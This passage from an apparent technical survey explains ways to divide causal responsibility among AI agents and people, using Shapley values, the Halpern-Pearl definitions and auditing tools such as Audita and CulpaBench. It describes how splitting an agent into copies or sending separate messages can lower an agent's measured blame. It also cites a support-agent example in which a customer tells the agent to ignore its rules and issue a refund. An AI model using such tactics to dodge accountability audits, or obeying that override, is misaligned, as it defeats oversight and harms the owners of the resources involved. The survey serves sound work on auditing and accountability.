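An operator can change an agent's Shapley value by splitting the agent into copies. If A is split into two copies in the two cases with a release of 30 units, and B stays as it is, the effect depends on whether either copy can file A's request alone or both have to act.

| A's total share of 30 units | Either A's or B's request is enough | Both A's and B's requests are necessary |
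|---|---|---|
| A is a single agent | 15 | 15 |
| Two copies, and either can file A's request | 20 | 10 |
| Two copies, and both must act to file it | 10 | 20 |

If any of the three agents could have obtained the release alone, each gets 10 units, so A's two copies get 20 in total. If the release requires a request from B and one from either copy, B adds 30 units unless it joins first. B joins first in a third of the orders, so its share rises to 20 units and each copy gets 5.

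More copies make the effect larger. With nine copies that can each file A's request, A's total is 27 units if any request is enough and 3 if the release also requires B's request. Adding copies lowers each copy's degree of responsibility when any one request is enough, but it can raise or lower A's Shapley total. An operator who knew the approval rule could choose the arrangement that charged fewer units.

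Delegation causes a similar problem. In the basic grant case, suppose that the members of a group follow their usual rules and everyone else does nothing. No units leave the pool unless A, S1 and H all take part, so each has a share of 13⅓ of the 40 units. If A's instruction passes through ten more assistants, there are thirteen agents with about 3.1 units each. A's degree of responsibility stays at 1, but its share falls by more than three quarters. (The earlier calculation that gave all 40 units to H divided the effect of A's instruction among later agents, and it held their actions fixed instead of their rules.)

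We can prevent this by dividing the total first among parties, and then dividing each party's share among its members. A and everything that acts on its instructions count as one party. In the grant case, A's party and H then have 20 units each, no matter how many assistants relay the instruction. This requires the auditor to know which agents belong to A, and an assistant that works for several clients may not belong to any single party.

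### Dividing responsibility for an event

The Shapley value can also divide responsibility for an event that either happens or doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) represents the agents' choices as a game tree that records what each agent knew when it acted. It gives a group the value 1 if the group contains a responsible group, and 0 otherwise. An agent's share of responsibility is its Shapley value, and the shares add up to 1 unless nobody could have affected the outcome.

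They define a responsible group in three ways, each of which requires that no smaller group would do:

- Forward responsibility: the group has a strategy that guarantees avoiding the outcome, whatever the others do.
- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in the actual sequence of events, the group could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome, given what it knew.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group would have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their strategies.

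The third definition corresponds to the but-for test for groups. In the earlier example of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, it gives that marksman a share of 1. The first two definitions give each marksman a share of 1/10, because none knows who has the live bullet.

Shares and degrees can rank agents differently. In one example, avoiding an outcome requires player 3 and either player 1 or player 2. A degree based on the size of the smallest responsible group is 1/2 for all three players, but their shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The degree does not reflect that player 3 belongs to both groups. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which one state of a system is decisive in a single combination of three states and another is decisive in hundreds of combinations of four. The rule based on the smallest combination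 gives more responsibility to the first state, and the Shapley value gives more to the second.

The shares also depend on an agent's influence on others. In another example from Baier and colleagues, three people hurt in a car accident each need help from a different bystander. Four bystanders arrive one after another, only the first helps, and somebody dies. If the other three would have refused no matter what anyone else did, each has a causal share of 1/3. If the fourth would instead have helped after seeing the third help, the third could have saved everyone by helping, so the third's share is 2/3 and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. An AI agent whose example other agents follow would have a larger share than its followers.

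This method handles preemption poorly. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, Baier and colleagues hold the two children equally responsible. They object to clearing Billy, as one would under the HP definition, by holding fixed that his rock did not hit, because nobody chose that. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot at the same moment, unaware of each other, and argue that both would be condemned morally and legally, whichever bullet arrived first.

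That reasoning may be right about the assassins' guilt, but in the grant case with a late request, it makes B responsible for 20 of the 40 units, although B's request moved none of them. To give B a share of 0, an auditor would first have to exclude requests that H never acted on and then apply the Shapley value to the rest.

### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, derive shares from the NESS test. They accept that a single causal claim, like a claim that someone is pregnant, is either true or false, but argue that an action can make many specific contributions to the same outcome. Its overall contribution is the sum of these, so it can vary in degree.

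In one example, an injured jogger is trapped under a tree trunk. Three walkers lift the trunk, although any two of them would have been enough. Each walker belongs to two of the three sufficient pairs, so their contributions are equal.

The count depends on which sets are included. The strong NESS test requires every element of a set to be necessary for the set to be sufficient, while the weak test requires only the action in question to be necessary, so the set may contain superfluous elements. Braham and van Hees prefer the weak test for measuring contributions. Their measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which measures a voter's power by the number of groups in which that voter is decisive and scales the voters' scores to add up to 1.

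The choice of test affects the shares. Suppose again that a release of 30 units requires a request from B and one from either of A's two copies, and that all three agents file. Under the weak test, B is necessary in three sufficient sets: the two pairs that include B, and the set of all three agents. Each copy is necessary in only one. B therefore gets 3/5 of the release, or 18 units, and the copies get 12 between them. The strong test counts only the two pairs, so B gets 15 units and the copies get 15 between them. Under the Shapley value, B gets 20 and the copies get 10. All three methods use the same facts about which agents are necessary in which sets, and their shares all add up to 30.

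### Dividing a group's blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left open how to divide the blame when every member of a group could expect the others to cause the harm anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern measure the blameworthiness of groups and then use the Shapley value to divide it. In their version of the fishing example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die.

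A group's blameworthiness depends on how much it could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and on how difficult or expensive that would have been. The formula is the same as for individuals, with a joint effort in place of a single action. The fishermen might have paid for sensors on their boats or lobbied for a legal limit. If they have no common language, coordination is so difficult that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If coordination would have been easy, inexpensive and effective, the group's blameworthiness is close to 1, and each of 100 identically placed fishermen gets about 0.01.

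Copies of an AI agent with a shared message channel could probably coordinate much more easily than the fishermen, so this method would assign the group high total blame. Each copy's blame would still be small if there were many copies, so an auditor should report the group's total blame too.

Friedenberg and Halpern also give an example in which a seven-member committee rejects a bill that needs four votes. The first five members vote no. They all believe that members can pressure one another to vote yes, but they disagree about some details. The table compares the other four with the first.

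| Member | Difference from the first member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | changing their own vote costs 500 instead of 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | expects pressure to be less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | thinks each other member is 40 instead of 60 percent likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

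The third member's share is higher than the first's, although the group's total is lower. A member's own vote matters more when pressure on others achieves less. Each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the shares in the last column are not parts of one total. To get shares that add up, an auditor would have to use the same beliefs and costs for everyone.

Some philosophers reject the efficiency axiom for blame. In 1968, David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. The objection has less force for a pool, since units are countable, but it applies to the case where a release takes two requests, because no particular 15 of the 30 units came from A's request.

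Shares are useful in law even where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss. Friedenberg and Halpern note that a defendant who has paid the full damages can try to recover part from the others, and a court then has to decide how much each should pay. They cite Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez (2016), who applied the Shapley value to cases where each wrongdoer's damage depends on what earlier wrongdoers did, and found that the results seem to agree with some past court decisions.

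### What an agent adds and what it passes on

None of these shares distinguishes an agent that starts something from one that only passes it on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction by comparing what a variable adds with what it inherits. If a train arrives late because it waited for another late train, its intrinsic contribution to later delays is only the delay it added itself. In another of the paper's examples, three authors take turns adding a section to a document. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote, although the last author could have changed all three sections and so, in another sense, had the most influence.

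To calculate intrinsic contributions, we give each variable its own source of randomness and write the outcome as a function of these sources alone. We then measure how much learning each source's value reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This reduction can depend on which sources we already know, so we take the Shapley average over all orders of learning them.

Suppose that, over many occasions, A gives its instruction half the time, S1 always passes it on, and H independently approves 80 percent of the requests he gets. The release is 40 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 40² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 384. If we learn whether A gave the instruction, the expected remaining variance is 128. If we instead learn whether H is willing to approve, it is 320. A's contribution is therefore

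½ × [(384 − 128) + (320 − 0)] = 288,

which is 75 percent of the variance. H's contribution is the other 96, or 25 percent, and S1's is 0. Ten more assistants that always passed the instruction on would also have 0 and would not reduce A's figure. This meets the requirement to credit the originator better than any of the other shares.

The result depends on where the model starts. If the log leaves out A's instruction, S1 appears to be the source and gets A's 75 percent. If the model includes an operator whose orders A always follows, the operator gets the 75 percent and A gets 0. Janzing and colleagues consider this appropriate, because someone who didn't know that a document had earlier writers might credit the last one with all of it.

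A more serious problem for auditing a pool is that the method divides uncertainty, not units. If A asked for capacity every time, its instruction would never vary, so its contribution would be 0 and H would get all the remaining variance, even though A was steadily draining the pool. Janzing and colleagues defend dividing uncertainty in the case of trains by arguing that a large average delay is a fault in the timetable, while a large variation points to problems in running the trains. For a pool, though, the steady drain may be the main concern.

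Usage statistics alone can't determine these contributions either. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a random secret key. Without the key, the encrypted text is statistically independent of the original, although the original clearly contributed to it. An auditor has to know how the variables produce the outcome as well as how often they occur together.

### The size of a harm

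We could also measure how much worse off an action leaves someone, without dividing the loss among agents. This requires a baseline. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens and colleagues, 2022) compares the result of an action with what would have happened under a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern) instead uses a default level of well-being and requires that the action actually caused an outcome below it.

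The two baselines give different figures in the grant case with a late request. Suppose B requests 10 units and A's default action is not to ask. The first baseline measures how many more units the pool would have kept if A had not asked. It would have ended up with 90 units instead of 60, so the loss is 30. If B had also wanted 40, the loss would be 0. Under the second baseline, the owner is entitled to a full pool of 100 units, so the loss is the 40 units that A's instruction took, whatever B wanted.

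Neither figure is a share. In the basic grant case, A, S1 and H each caused a shortfall of 40 units, and adding these gives 120, the same false total as the but-for test. An owner can use measures of harm to judge how serious each agent's action was, but still needs a separate rule for dividing the loss.

### Shares for operators, developers and institutions

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility among the people and organisations behind an AI system. A party's causal contribution κ is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if we remove or neutralise that party's decisions. Responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and otherwise 0. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example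 through standards or monitoring, so that the total is 1.

The method assigns every software component to whoever developed, deployed or maintains it. An operator therefore can't reduce its responsibility by running more copies, since removing the operator's decisions removes every copy. The foreseeability standard is objective, so a party can't escape responsibility by keeping poor records.

However, κ is a but-for measure. If A's operator and B's operator each file a request and either request is enough, κ is 0 for both, and the institutions bear all the responsibility. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evasion, but it forbids only ignoring parties whose κ is above 0, so it does not apply here.

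Their conditions also leave the size of the institutional share open. If the release required both requests and both operators could foresee it, κ is 1 for each operator, so their shares must be equal. Shares of 1/2 each, with nothing for the institutions, satisfy the conditions, and so do shares of 1/10 each, with 4/5 for the institutions. Someone has to decide how much responsibility the two operators bear in total before the formula can divide it between them.

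### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers object to the project because they think causation is all or nothing. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, discusses a debate about war in which Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. That argument depends on causal contributions having sizes. Victor Tadros has questioned whether the size of a contribution makes much difference to liability.

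*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises Sartorio's main argument, which compares two pairs of assassins. In the first pair, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, while in the second, both bullets were needed. Each assassin in the first pair contributed more if a cause's degree depends on how close it comes to being sufficient, but each assassin in the second pair contributed more if the degree depends on how close the cause comes to being necessary. Sartorio sees no general way to resolve this conflict.

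Her two pairs have the same structure as the two releases of 30 units. Closeness to sufficiency corresponds to what each agent would have obtained alone, and closeness to necessity corresponds to what would have stayed in the pool without that agent. The Shapley value weights these two quantities equally, so it assigns each agent 15 units in both cases. Efficiency and symmetry already require an equal split between two identical agents, so the result shows only how to divide a total once we have decided that the parts must add up to it, and does not show that either criterion is the right measure of causation.

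Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, that there are many ways to assign degrees of causation, and they see no reason to prefer one. According to Illari and colleagues, Baron et al. think we could use degrees to allocate responsibility only if they gave a stable ranking of an outcome's causes. Baron et al. also suspect that people who give graded answers are really reporting how confident they are that something was a cause.

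*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas 2022) defends the opposite view, noting that people routinely ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Sartorio accepts, as do Baron and colleagues, that a company responsible for 80 percent of the pollution seems to be more of a cause than one responsible for 20 percent, but they attribute this to a difference in something other than causation. That explanation is plausible for simple pools. When A adds 30 units and B adds 20, we can say that each fully caused its own addition and that A's was larger.

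Illari and colleagues argue that the psychological evidence is harder to explain away. In experiments by Kevin O'Neill and others (2022), some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so their ratings can't have measured only confidence. In studies of cooking contests where one high score was enough for the team to succeed, people rated each of three high scorers as less of a cause than a sole high scorer, as the degree of responsibility predicts.

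They also argue that scientists need degrees of causation to choose among causes. A British government map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a list of 108 causes does little to help someone decide where to intervene. Several measures can be useful for this purpose, even if they give different results. But they agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility, and they cite Sara Bernstein's doubts about that connection.

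Alex Kaiserman takes a position between the two sides. He treats causation as all or nothing, but holds that several events can contribute to a single instance of it to different degrees. This is close to what the owner of a pool needs, since agents can contribute different amounts to one release without any of them having caused it more than another.

The reply that measures need not be unique works for research, where an investigator can use several at once. It works less well for dividing units, because each unit can be assigned only once. If a release of 30 units required a request from B and one from either of A's copies, A's share is 10, 12 or 15 units, depending on the rule. An owner could publish one of these rules before anyone files a request, so that every applicant knew how shares would be calculated. The shares would then get their authority from agreement on the rule, and an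 applicant who disputed a share could not settle the matter by pointing to further facts about what caused the release.

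## Can the measures be computed for working AI systems, and how accurate are they?

An owner who has published a rule for dividing units still has to apply it to a real system. So does an auditor who wants degrees of responsibility. Each of them needs:

- a causal model of the system, with an equation for each variable
- a record of what happened that is complete enough to determine the context
- a way to find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently

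In the grant case, the equations supplied all of this. For a working system, the auditor has to work out the equations from code, written rules and experiments, and then search for causes and witnesses.

### How long the search takes

Recomputing a causal model after one intervention is quick, but the number of interventions to try makes the problem difficult, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. Du and Chen note that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

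The versions of the HP definition differ in how hard it is to check a witness. Under the modified definition, we can check a single variable's witness by making the changes, recomputing the model once and seeing whether the outcome disappears. A joint cause takes more work, because AC3 also requires that no smaller part of it has a witness. Under the original and updated definitions, even a single variable's witness is hard to check, because the sufficiency condition must hold for every subset of the remaining variables. The questions therefore fall into the following complexity classes.

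| Question | What establishes a "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is one variable a cause under the modified definition? | a witness, checked by one recomputation | NP |
| Are several variables a joint cause under the modified definition? | a witness, and no witness for any smaller part | DP |
| Is one variable a cause under the original or updated definition? | a witness that passes every sufficiency check | Σ₂ᵖ |

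NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers we can check quickly given the right evidence. The answer to a DP problem is "yes" when one NP question has the answer "yes" and another has the answer "no". Checking the evidence for a Σ₂ᵖ problem can require a further search, so these problems are probably harder than those in NP.

To compute Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, we need to find the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on the agent's action. With 1,000 variables, we can ask whether 500 changes are enough, then 250 or 750, and so on, which takes about ten questions. The degree of blame requires computing the degree of responsibility in every situation the agent considered possible.

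An approximate search can be much faster in typical cases. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds each set of changes by picking a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either stopping or adding another change. It focuses later attempts on sets similar to those that gave promising results. Once it finds a set that changes the outcome, it skips every larger set containing that one, because those can't be minimal.

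They tested the method on three card games that two simulated partners had failed to win. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within about 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. A complete search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a brute-force search can find the right answer long before it has tried everything. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also compared how many steps each method took to reach the right answer. In one set of games, their method took about a fifth as many steps as a brute-force search of the same tree, and in four other sets it took at least 30 percent fewer.

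Most of these games had exact answers to compare with the results. An auditor of a new system would not have them, and a search that stops too early can make an agent's degree of responsibility too high or too low. If the search finds that changing A's and B's actions together prevents the outcome, but misses that changing A's alone would be enough, it gives each agent a degree of 1/2, although A's should be 1 and B's may be 0. The tests also limited each set to four changes, so the search would find no cause for the unanimous decision of a committee of eleven, where six votes have to change.

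### When different models fit the same behaviour

A faster search does not help if the causal model is uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when agents act partly at random, several causal models can reproduce their behaviour exactly but imply different counterfactual outcomes.

Suppose A can word its request plainly or urgently, and H approves 80 percent of urgent requests and 40 percent of plain ones. A sent an urgent request and H approved it. We want to know whether he would have refused a plain one. The approval rates do not determine this, because they don't show how his reactions to the two wordings go together. We can model his mood as a random number between 0 and 1 in at least three ways:

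- Shared draw: he approves an urgent request if the number is below 0.8, and a plain one if the same number is below 0.4.
- Separate draws: each wording has its own random number, independent of the other.
- Opposed draw: he approves an urgent request if the number is below 0.8, and a plain one if the same number is above 0.6.

The table gives the probability that the urgent wording was a but-for cause of the approval. In the last column, both approval rates are changed to 50 percent.

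| Model | Urgent 80 percent, plain 40 percent | Both 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 1/2 | 0 |
| Separate draws | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Opposed draw | 3/4 | 1 |

In the last column, the wording has no average effect, but it was certainly irrelevant under one model and certainly decisive under another. Observing more requests would not show which model is correct, because all three predict the same approval rates.

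To get definite answers, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a Gumbel-Max model, a type of causal model that Oberst and Sontag introduced. Each possible result gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The result with the highest score occurs, so each result has the correct probability of occurring. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we work out which random numbers are compatible with the actual result, then keep those numbers, change the probabilities and see which result has the highest score.

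Under this assumption, a different result would have occurred only if the change made that result more likely relative to the actual one. When there are only two possible results, the assumption gives the same answer as the shared draw. So if H approves half of all requests whatever their wording, and he approved the actual request, he would also have approved a plain one. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the approval rates.

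A language model running on known software is an easier case than H, because the code that turns its probabilities into words also determines how it uses random draws. An auditor with that code and the original random seed could in principle find out what the model would have written if given a different instruction. The auditor needs the exact program that ran, because two programs that give every word the same probability may use their draws differently.

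Even when the model and the random draws are known, the choice of definition can greatly change the result. In their 250 games of a team version of the card game Goofspiel, Triantafyllou and colleagues recalculated the partners' degrees of responsibility after making two corrections. The first used their information-state criterion to move actions from the cause to the contingency. The second removed any cause that, together with its contingency, contained more actions than necessary.

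Correcting these errors changed the partners' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the rule for calculating responsibility. The total adds the changes for both partners, so it can be at most 200 percent. Most games would show smaller changes. Removing oversized causes changed the result of Chockler and Halpern's rule in only one of the 250 games.

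Those figures apply when the researchers know every shuffle and random choice. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also tested their search without this knowledge. For each game, they drew ten sets of random choices consistent with the moves and averaged the resulting degrees. In more than 75 percent of runs, both partners' degrees were within 0.25 of the correct values. An error of 0.25 is still large, equal to the difference in degree between an action one change away from being pivotal and one three changes away. More computing time would not necessarily reduce the error, because the moves may not contain enough information about the random choices.

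### Rerunning language-model agents

Nobody can write a simple equation for how a language model responds to a message, but researchers can run the model itself instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that changes one step of a recorded run and has the agent continue from there.

In his example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made one step earlier, so blaming it would not help a developer fix the fault.

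The program can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model. Its main intervention is to redraw a step by letting the same model choose again in the same situation. It then continues the run many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs, with a confidence interval.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Redrawing a later step no longer prevents the run from failing.

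This rule can pick the wrong agent as the originator. Suppose A, facing the same task again, would give its instruction half the time, S1 would always pass it on, and H would approve 80 percent of requests. In the run under investigation, the units left the pool. Redrawing A's decision prevents the release 60 percent of the time, and redrawing H's prevents it 20 percent. With enough reruns, the rule selects H because he acted later, even though redrawing A's decision prevents the release three times as often. With only ten reruns of H's decision, two of which end in refusal, his effect isn't statistically clear, so the rule selects A.

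Redrawing, like the measure of intrinsic contributions, fails to detect the influence of an agent that always makes the same choice. The auditor would instead have to force the agent to act differently.

For failures that need several bad steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, with steps in place of agents. The value of a group of steps is the probability of failure when those steps keep their actual actions and the program redraws the rest. The number of groups doubles with each additional step, so the program estimates the shares from a random sample of orderings of the steps.

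He tested it on an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The third step has no effect. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for the third. They add up to 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91, which implies that each relevant step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the earlier step's measured effect is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, while the later step's is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Adding these single-step effects would give 1.61 instead of 0.91.

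In another artificial model with three steps, the program correctly identified the middle step as decisive. These tests show that the estimators work as designed, but they provide little evidence about long runs with many agents.

Reruns have practical limits too. A hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt even at its least random setting, because the server's rounding errors depend on how many requests it is processing together. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A model running alone on a local computer with a fixed seed reproduces them exactly. His demonstrations use simulated tools, since repeating a payment would have real consequences. If an agent persuaded a human officer, the auditor can't rerun the officer as if he had never read the agent's message.

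### Finding the agent at fault from a log

When rerunning the system is impossible, developers can use a language model to identify the agent and step at fault from the log. The Who&When benchmark, introduced in 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs. The best accuracy that year was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. They also tried a version of their auditing system, Audita, that only reads the log.

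| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge reads it step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge narrows it down by halves | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita, reading the log only | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The step scores are about twice the 2025 figure, but the agent scores have not improved. Qwen2.5-72B is an older model, so current models may score higher.

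*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking stage. One model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, then several others re-examine the log with different prompts and vote, with votes weighted by their stated confidence. The researchers use the proposals, criticisms and votes to train the first model further. They report that the trained model outperforms earlier methods on the Who&When and Aegis-Bench benchmarks. Neither the initial proposal nor the vote was accurate enough without this training.

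They also criticise methods based on reruns, because changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination, which can make the conclusion unstable. Measuring a distribution of outcomes, as Shah does, shows the auditor how large this instability is but doesn't remove it.

A method could score well on a benchmark without measuring causal responsibility well. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a single action would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test, so it identifies no step when two agents each make an error that would have been enough to cause the failure. Shah's rule selects the latest step that matters, so the two methods can pick out different agents in the same run even when both are applied correctly.

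The benchmark also labels only one culprit per run. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 percent of the Who&When runs, an agent with a duty to check or coordinate, such as a verifier, stayed silent through the decisive error but was not the labelled culprit. A method that blamed the silent agent would score lower even if speaking up would have prevented the failure.

### How Audita grades agents

Audita avoids the single-culprit format by combining a secure record, reruns and degrees of responsibility. It works as follows:

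1. Each agent signs its messages, including their citations and intended effects. The system regularly seals the record with a cryptographic summary, so that anyone can detect later changes.
2. The auditor specifies the outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a person. Audita collects the verified messages that lead to it through citations.
3. The production test removes messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
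4. Audita grades the remaining causes with the responsibility formula for the modified HP definition. An agent receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
5. Audita reruns the events without the cause and reports it only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.
6. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent was a cause and also broke a registered duty.

When messages are missing, Audita reports a range instead of a single grade. Suppose two agents each sent a command that would have been enough to cause an accident, and the record of one command is lost. The other agent's grade is then between 1/2 and 1, because the missing command may or may not have contributed. This satisfies the requirement that a measure should not produce a definite figure when the records are incomplete.

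Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and generated three sets of 480 cases, of which only 57, 47 and 41 ended in failure. The table gives the average distance between each method's grades and the reference answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

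| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, causal grades only | 0.408 |
| Audita, with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, with duties but without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The judge did badly partly because most failures had more than one responsible agent. A solver and the aggregator shared responsibility in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures. (The paper gives the range as 95 to 98 percent, but 43 of 47 is 91 percent.)

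Causal grading alone had a large error because the reference answers give 0 to any agent that broke no duty. In one of the paper's accident scenarios, two planners each issue a command that would be enough to cause an accident, a dispatcher passes the commands on, and a robot carries them out. The planners have degree 1/2 each, while the dispatcher and robot each have degree 1 because removing either one would have prevented the accident. In the reference answer, the planners also get 1/2 each, but the dispatcher and robot get 0. If we scale each set of grades to add up to 1 and take half the sum of the absolute differences, the error is 2/3, which matches the reported 0.667.

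Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because a solver can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake. With the correct answers available, Audita counts that mistake as a breach, but in the reference answers it is not one. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, since an agent whose honest mistake caused harm would have to be both cleared and caught.

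Audita's advantage over the Shapley value is less clear than its advantage over the judge. Even without using duties, the Shapley method had an error of 0.223, compared with Audita's 0.159, and its error varied across the three sets of cases by almost as much as that difference. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the agents, the Shapley method did better, with an error of 0.041 compared with Audita's 0.111.

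### Tests with planted answers

Du and Chen also built a benchmark called CulpaBench, which simulates accidents in a facility with several robots. Its main test uses five structures, with 300 random variations of each:

- Redundancy: either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident.
- Inert twin: the messages are the same as in redundancy, but a locked machine stops one command from having any effect.
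- Preemption: someone halts a dangerous command before it takes effect, and a later command causes the accident.
- Omission: a supervisor fails to send a required order to halt.
- Chain: several agents pass on a reckless instruction.

| Method | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita, with duties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita, causal grades only | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
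| Judge, whole log at once | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Changing one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |

Changing one step at a time fails completely when two commands are redundant, because removing either one leaves the other in place. It finds only the agents that passed the commands on. In the omission cases, causal grading assigns equal blame to the agent whose ordinary command moved the robot and the supervisor who failed to halt it, so distinguishing them requires the registered duty.

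Causal grading makes no errors on chains, even though the paper describes every agent in a chain as a full cause and only one as having changed the instruction for the worse. Apparently, a faithful relay's grade counts as correct under the reference answers in a chain but not in the redundancy cases. Audita's relay labels help a reader identify the originator, but the grades do not.

In another 300 cases, an outside event caused the accident and no agent was responsible. Audita assigned no blame in these cases, but the language-model judges held an agent responsible every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". This is strong evidence against using such judges alone, at least with the model tested.

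Audita's perfect scores are weaker evidence for its measure of responsibility. The reference answers are Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, restricted to agents that broke a duty, and Audita calculates the same quantity. Du and Chen computed the reference answers with separate code, so the match shows that Audita implements the measure correctly, but not that the measure is right. The Shapley value necessarily scores badly where it divides responsibility differently, and Audita would have been marked wrong in those cases if the reference answers had been Shapley shares.

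The finding of culpability depends just as much on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen changed the registered standard but kept the causal facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8 percent of cases. An operator who writes the duties therefore has a large influence on the result.

The tests also make little use of holding other variables at their actual values, the feature that distinguishes the modified HP definition from the but-for test. Once the production test has removed preempted commands, no remaining message in these models can prevent the harm. Identifying a cause therefore never requires holding anything fixed, and the causes are the same events that the NESS test would find.

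To make the accidents realistic, Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of the records describes an overdetermined accident, and only one involves a chain of delegation. The benchmark's redundancy cases come from legal and philosophical writing instead.

### From small tests to working systems

The production test keeps Audita's search small by removing messages that had no effect, but search time still roughly doubles with each remaining candidate. An exact search took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face, with about 700 participants, would need an approximate search or a model that groups agents.

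Exact reruns also require open models, fixed seeds and a server that handles one rerun at a time. With hosted models, Audita can only estimate how much removing a cause would have reduced the risk. Its proofs assume that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel. Signatures can protect messages in that channel from forgery, but they can't reveal messages sent outside it.

Audita does not use the m/k rule, so an agent can lower its grade by sending its assistants separate messages instead of one message to all of them. If A sends ten messages, any one of which would have been enough for the release, its grade is 1/10 instead of 1. Du and Chen prove that splitting a command into parts does not change an agent's grade, but their proof covers only commands that need every part to arrive in order to work.

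Audita is so far a preprint from August 2026, tested in small simulated settings with older open models. Du and Chen acknowledge that they have not tried it on physical robots or production systems. It also applies only to outcomes that become true at a particular time, so it does not cover harm that accumulates without crossing a threshold. For example, an auditor could use it to ask who caused a pool to fall below 20 units, but not who was responsible for a slow drain that never reached a specified limit.

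## Could these measures be used to limit an AI agent's influence?

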